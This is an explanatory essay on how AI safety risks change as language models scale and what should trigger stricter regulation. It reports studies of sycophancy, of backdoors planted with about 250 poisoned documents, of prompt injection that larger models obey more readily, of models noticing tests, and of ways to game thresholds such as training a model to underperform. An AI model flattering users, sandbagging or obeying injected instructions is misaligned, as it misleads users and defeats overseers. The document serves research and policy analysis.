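# Scaling AI responsibly: which safety practices should accompany larger models

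## What grows when an AI model is scaled up?

Responsible scaling is the idea that an AI developer should match each increase in its models' abilities with safety work: tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft and misuse, and a readiness to slow down if that work falls behind. It responds to how developers have improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have done this in large part by keeping methods that already worked and using bigger models, more text and more computing power, which is commonly called "scaling". These quantities do not always grow together, which matters for any proposal that safety should grow with them.

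### Parameters, data and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and "model size" means how many of them there are. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Training sets these numbers. Developers measure training data in tokens and training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

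Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text and code. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. After training, the model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a longer chain uses more compute.

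### The Chinchilla scaling law

Researchers score pretraining by its loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. (Log-perplexity is another name for the same number.) Lower is better. The best-known formula for how loss falls with scale comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the final losses:

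L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text can't be fully predicted. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of data. The constants in the 2022 paper were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

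A second rule gives training compute in FLOP as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction for each token, which comes to 2ND. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4ND.

Chinchilla, the model the scaling law is named after, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten raises compute a hundredfold, to about 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but lowers the predicted loss only to 1.81.

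A hundred times the compute lowers the total loss only slightly, but it halves the avoidable part above the floor, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The model's average uncertainty shrinks from that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens to that of a choice among six. Enlarging the model alone would reduce the loss less. If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of at least 1.85 even for an infinitely large model.

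Hoffmann and colleagues therefore advised in their 2022 paper that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended about 3.2 times as much of each, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

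The constants have not held up as well as the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 equation fitted them badly, partly because of rounding in the 2022 paper and partly because its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the 2022 paper's other two methods. The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) bring the ratio back to about 20. The table applies both sets.

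| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla on both inputs | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

(A fuller count by Hoffmann and colleagues gives Gopher 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP; the 6ND rule is an approximation.)

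Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also checked the ratio of 20 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper disagreed with a standard formula by up to 15.2%, but refitting the law with the alternative counts gave nearly the same answer. The exact numbers depend on the data. In the fits in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the floor E is 1.857 in one run on Wikipedia text and 1.367 in one on Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. The equation may not be the best one either, since a modified law in *Skaling* (2026) has lower errors in most of that paper's comparisons. The third decimal place of any predicted loss therefore means little, but the general shape, a smooth fall with diminishing returns, is much better supported.

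### Why "size" is now shorthand

People still say "larger models" when they mean more capable ones. Around 2020 this was a fair approximation, because most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and differed mainly in their parameter counts. By 2022 it no longer held, since Chinchilla scored better than Gopher with a quarter as many parameters.

Developers have since moved much further in that direction. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's, though the model is roughly a ninth of the size. This is consistent with the scaling law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer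 many questions has reason to train a small model well past that ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run for each answer.

Compute is also an imperfect measure, because a better training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations. Researchers therefore also use the term "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithmic efficiency as additional compute.

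The formula also covers only pretraining, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in a post about its own pretraining that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. A developer can therefore make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, without changing N, D or L.

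Pretraining still matters. OpenAI's post describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. It also reports an unusually steep fall in pretraining loss during 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. OpenAI is describing its own work, with losses measured on its private code, and the post does not establish how much each stage contributed to recent progress. In any case, parameter count alone has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

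### Inputs, capability and risk

People tend to conflate inputs, capability, and risk when they argue about scaling. Inputs are the parameters, data, and compute the developer puts in. Capability is what the resulting model can do. Risk is how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

Inputs are the easiest to measure, and a developer knows them before training starts, which is much of their appeal to legislators who write compute limits into law. They predict average loss well but particular abilities badly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed this with results from GPT-3 and other models. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The loss fell smoothly throughout.

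Some of that abruptness may come from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all three digits are right, and errors in each digit are independent, then 8% accuracy on whole answers means about 43% per digit, and 80% means about 93%. The underlying skill could have improved quite steadily. That steadiness is useful to researchers who know in advance which skill to track and what partial success at it looks like, but less useful to developers deciding whether to release a model, because harm usually depends on whether the whole task succeeds.

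A model's capabilities can also go unnoticed after training. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models descriptions of real defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Both the ability and the bias had grown with scale, and the researchers found them only because they happened to test the models on this task.

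The risk a model poses also depends on who can use it, with what tools, behind which safeguards, and against what defences. The same weights (the file of trained parameters) pose a different level of risk on a secured server than on a public download site. In a mild example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3 tuned for role-play, found inputs that let them use more or less the whole of GPT-3 for any purpose. A more capable model is also not worse in every respect. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, but its average toxicity score across 25,000 unprompted texts was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a difference Hoffmann and colleagues considered negligible.

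### How the question arose, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI treated these quantities as one in the first prominent attempt to tie precautions to scale. In February 2019, its *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which had more than ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor, and announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear of malicious uses such as fake news and automated spam. The company published a version with 117 million parameters instead. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study each before the next came out. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, then one with 774 million, and in November the full model with 1.5 billion. Parameter count served as the measure of danger at every stage, although OpenAI also weighed other factors, including how soon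 others could copy the work.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 irritated many researchers, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated the model by August. OpenAI reported at the final release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. During the delay, one group of its research partners showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another asked people to rate the credibility of its output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the version half its size. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to publish. It is impossible to say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm, since copies of the model already existed elsewhere. The tactic kept its advocates, but it fails if the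 weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that this happened when Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, whose weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a company can estimate in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall. But companies can't make comparable forecasts of the model's specific abilities or harms. They therefore have an incentive to build larger models before they know how to release them safely, and at the time the field had no agreed standards for safe deployment.

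On 27 October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which set out nine processes for companies developing the most advanced AI. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a company would assess risks before developing or deploying a model and define in advance the level of risk it would not accept. It would commit to specific safeguards for each such threshold, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It would also adapt its safeguards to each stage of deployment, share risk assessments with governments and other developers, and submit to internal and external checks.

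The document ties its thresholds to capabilities, which it calls "the key driver of risk", and does not use parameter counts. The UK government presented the practices as options and mandated none of them. Leading companies published their own safety policies the same day, at ministers' request, and *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK government publication, stated that several were already putting responsible capability scaling into practice. Determining when a model had reached a threshold was harder. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, but conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably.

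## Which safety problems get worse with scale, and which get easier?

The evidence that safety problems grow with model size is mixed, which complicates the argument for matching safety work to scale. Some failures have become more common in larger models. But planting hidden behaviour through training data takes about the same number of documents at every size researchers have tried, and larger models respond better to some kinds of safety training. Developers also tend to change their methods whenever they build a larger model, so what looks like an effect of size often has other causes.

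### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Most abilities improve as pretraining loss falls, but in "inverse scaling" a model gets worse at a task as its loss falls. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected examples through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted 99 sets of test questions, and the organisers ran them on models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), with training compute between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize. The winning tasks were easy for people, with crowdworkers agreeing with the intended answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked.

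One task asked for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had memorised the saying more firmly. McKenzie and colleagues traced other failures to faulty human reasoning in the training data, to easier tasks that resembled the real one, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The task closest to a security problem tested prompt injection, in which the text a model is given to process contains commands. Models had to copy out sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models trained with around 10²¹ FLOP could do this, but those trained with more compute did worse because they began to obey the instructions. Some of the worst results came from models with extra training in following instructions.

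Many of these trends did not hold in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about 4.5 times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, while performance fell and then recovered on six and improved throughout on one. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one it resembles, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models manage the real one. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks.

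The recovery was often partial. PaLM's largest model frequently did no better than its smallest, and prompt injection was among the four tasks that kept getting worse. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a logic task that earlier large models had got almost entirely wrong, yet it did worse on the memorised-quotes task than any GPT-3 model. A trend measured on smaller models can mislead in either direction, so a developer has to repeat the test on each new model.

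Inverse scaling persists in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models do worse. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% on these problems, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Selecting problems because smaller models did better on them exaggerates the gap, so the share of affected problems is more useful. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer before answering.

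### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that it increased with size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

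In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked PaLM models for opinions on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, and counted how often the models took the side of a user who had just described their own views. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. They also tested obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected these almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to agree with them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed them.

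Later studies don't show such a clear rise. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) put 17 models under pressure over five turns and recorded how long each one held out. In debates, the earlier trend seemed to reverse. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave way after an average of 0.83 turns at 7 billion parameters, 3.65 at 14 billion and 4.90 at 72 billion. Because the debate test tells the model to keep an assigned position, a high score partly measures how well the model follows instructions. In the two tests that assigned no position, the same models improved much less, from 0.72 to 1.32 turns when users pressed a stereotype and from 1.93 to 2.35 when a question contained a false premise.

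Whether a larger model is more sycophantic can also change between generations of the same product. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy from 1 (least) to 5 (most) on 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, Pro did slightly better than Flash, scoring 1.46 against 1.53. I would not put much weight on differences this small, especially as the judge was a Gemini model that also took part in the test and got the best score. The human check relied on five raters, including Keough and three family members.

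In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. But they compared only first replies, and in *FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. *FIGS* tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the problem persists in current systems. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them withhold agreement or support that the user deserved.

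A sycophancy score also does not measure harm. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann used a chatbot that was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Talking to it still brought people's decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it also told them things they had not considered. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Sycophancy is therefore still worth fixing, but the evidence since 2025 no longer supports the claim that it generally grows with model size.

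### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker may be able to plant documents that create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In earlier work, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text than most attackers could supply.

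Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100.

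The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion used to train the largest. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

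Souly and colleagues also tested whether larger models need the same number of poisoned documents only because they learn faster from each one, which would offset the extra clean data. They trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, so at these sizes diluting the poison made little difference even when model size stayed the same.

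As training data grows, the attacker's task stays the same, but the defender has more text to search. If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, the poison would make up one token in 36 million. That figure is an extrapolation, since the experiments stop at 260 billion tokens. A backdoor that produces gibberish is also fairly harmless and easy to detect once triggered. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, which is closer to what an attacker would want.

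### Safety training that works better on larger models

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find harmful outputs. In a second 2022 paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to make models say harmful things and to rate their own success from 0 to 4. The models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

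- a plain model, with one example conversation to show it the format;
- a model with 14 example conversations in its prompt that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 replies each time and offered only the two that a preference model rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling;
- a model trained with RLHF.

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three types showed no trend with size. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they avoided the question. The example conversations made no significant difference, even though they had appeared to work well in earlier tests with fixed questions.

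Larger models were therefore harder to attack only when they were trained with RLHF. But Ganguli and colleagues trained each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, so the improvement may have come from the larger preference models. The rejection-sampling models used the same preference models and didn't improve with size, which is some evidence that the preference models aren't the whole explanation. However, the rejection-sampling models were already hard to attack at 2.7 billion parameters, so they had less room to improve. About 50 of the workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, so the result may also reflect the habits of a small group. The workers typed their attacks by hand against models from 2022, so the result doesn't establish how well current models withstand expert or automated attacks.

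Research on sycophancy found a similar result. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on true and false claims accompanied by a user's opinion, to teach them that the opinion had no bearing on the truth. Models of every size then repeated users' opinions less often, by 4.7% to 10.0%. On the absurd sums, the larger models almost always resisted the user, while the 8-billion-parameter model began agreeing with every false statement. It may have been too small to distinguish the true claims in the training examples from the false ones. The fine-tuning also took little compute, at six hours on 512 chips for the 540-billion-parameter model.

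Both results fit the idea that larger models learn more readily from safety training. The prompt-injection result shows the drawback, because a model that follows its developer's instructions better may also follow an attacker's better.

### Do larger models fail systematically or erratically?

A model can make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. The difference matters for deciding which safety work to do. A capable model that consistently pursued the wrong goal might plan around its overseers, while erratic failures would look more like industrial accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

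error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". At 0 the model always fails the same way, and at 1 its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-relevant behaviour. Failures became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more erratic, although about as accurate, so the pattern is not only due to hard questions taking longer.

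As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

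Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more dependable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.15, with 0.05 from bias and 0.10 from variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, but the error from variance halves. In the Qwen3 tests, larger models made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions.

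It is also unclear whether long reasoning causes erratic failure. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for all but Sonnet 4, whereas we would expect it to rise if length itself were the cause. Models may instead reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced models fail at complex tasks, they are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal. However, their tasks all had a clear correct answer, and they acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, which a very capable model would then pursue consistently. They therefore give more priority to research on flawed training goals. Averaging several attempts reduced erratic errors on the science questions, but this helps little when a model acts in the world and can't undo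 its first attempt.

### Separating size from training method

How sycophancy changes with scale depends on the setting, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounders. The PaLM results illustrate how much such factors can matter. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, raised sycophancy in the 8-billion-parameter model by 26.0%, more than the 19.8% increase from making the untuned model almost eight times larger. Comparing a small untuned model with a large tuned one would therefore mix the two effects.

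Comparisons between successive commercial models are weak evidence about the effects of scale, because the newer model usually differs in data, post-training and release date as well as size. Any of these differences could explain a worse score. A better score is also hard to interpret, because improved safety training may have hidden a problem that grew with size.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. Ganguli and colleagues tested the plain model and each safety method at every size, and Souly and colleagues changed the amount of data without changing the model. Researchers can also follow one model through its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, using copies the developers saved after each stage. It ran three sycophancy tests on each model, which gave nine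 comparisons.

After instruction tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the kind of sycophancy. Agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.8%, but the model abandoned correct answers under pressure less often (53.4%, down from 65.9%).

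RLHF is commonly thought to cause sycophancy, but its effect may depend on the preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) followed a 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning and found that two forms of sycophancy increased while a third showed no clear trend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition for sycophancy to grow: sycophantic answers must be overrepresented among high-reward answers. Preference training could therefore increase sycophancy in one model and leave it unchanged in another, whatever their sizes.

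| Study | What the researchers compared | Largest model in the comparison | What they could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Three sizes, each as a plain model and with three safety methods | 52 billion | Larger models also had larger preference models |
| Souly and colleagues | Size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents | 13 billion | Size and data above 2 billion parameters |
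| Yang and colleagues | Training stages of the same model | 8 billion | Effects of size, since each model came from a different developer or recipe |
| Hong and colleagues | Sizes within a model family | 72 billion | Size and version in the Llama family, where the larger model was a later release |
| Keough | Larger and smaller products over three generations | Not stated | Size, training method and release date |

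The most careful experiments use small models, partly because such experiments require many training runs. By the 6ND rule, the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Outside researchers often lack basic information about larger systems. McKenzie and colleagues received GPT-4's scores privately but knew nothing about its size or training compute, so they could not place the scores on the compute axis of their charts. Developers could fill much of this gap by testing smaller versions of their own models, trained with the same methods, and publishing the results.

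A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how often it will misbehave, but a better guide to how much damage a failure could do, to the extent that larger models are more capable and people trust them with more consequential work. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as high. Failure rates may also become harder to measure. OpenAI expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as pretraining loss falls further, and expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested. If this forecast is right, a low failure rate in a test will be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model.

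## What should trigger stricter safety requirements: size, compute or capability?

A rule that tightens safety requirements as models advance needs a trigger, a measurement that determines when the stricter requirements apply. Parameter count is a poor choice now that small models often beat much larger ones. Legislators in Europe and California chose training compute. Developers' own policies rely mainly on tested capabilities, and Anthropic's early policy also used effective compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed log-perplexity. Choosing among these measures involves a trade-off, because the figures available before training provide little information about what a model can do, while capabilities can be tested only once a model exists.

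| Trigger | What it measures | When it is known | How a developer could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Estimated before training, calculated afterwards | Train a small model on a larger one's output; leave operations out of the count | Better methods and data; long reasoning after training |
| Effective compute | Operations, adjusted for more efficient methods | During and after training | Choose a flattering performance measure | Abilities the chosen measure does not track |
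| Measured capability | Results on tests of dangerous tasks | On a partly trained or finished model | Pick easy tests, make little effort, or train the model to underperform | Abilities nobody tested for or managed to bring out |
| Log-perplexity | Error in predicting text kept out of training | During and after pretraining | Choose the test text; train on similar text; move work into post-training | Gains made after pretraining |

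### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (Article 51(2), quoted in Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

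A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens to use that much compute.

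California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The strictest requirements apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks.

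President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked, had already used the figure of 10²⁶. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a general threshold would miss them. Heim and Koessler were unsure that any compute threshold suits such tools, because data quality matters more to their abilities and a low threshold would cover a great many developers.

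### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, don't claim that compute is a good measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

Their arguments are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, because it plans the model's size and data in advance. The calculation takes little work, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final pretraining run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic rental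 price for chips. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules also gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

They conclude from this that compute should determine which models are tested more closely, and that the test results should determine most of the safeguards. A regulator could require a few precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the weights, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they were unnecessary.

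In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute is a good enough measure even for choosing which models to examine. She argues that nobody had justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Harms linked to scale, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised data, already occur far below either threshold. She also thinks the laws specify FLOP so loosely that developers could easily exploit the gaps.

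Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The first example still holds when the models are compared by training compute. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Llama 3 8B. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly half of Llama 3 8B's total. Its poor performance therefore counts against parameter thresholds more than compute thresholds.

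Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They say the EU and US used compute as a first filter, not to make the final decision about safeguards. I think this answers her complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, since a first filter can be crude, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a fixed number goes out of date. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months.

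Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, together with a risk index built from several measures. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, it would flag the same share of models in a harmless year as in a dangerous one, and releasing many small models would shift the threshold. The index would be available late, because most of its inputs can only be measured once the model exists.

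### How reasoning models and cheaper training changed the dispute

Both papers came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because, in the large models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. They recognised that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

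That expectation has held up poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. A recital of the EU Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Neither includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release.

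*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular hypothesis that training compute and inference compute (the compute used to produce answers) trade off directly, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. On that assumption, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used a hundred times as much compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same numbers to illustrate how a very capable system could stay under a legal threshold. The actual trade-off probably differs from task to task.

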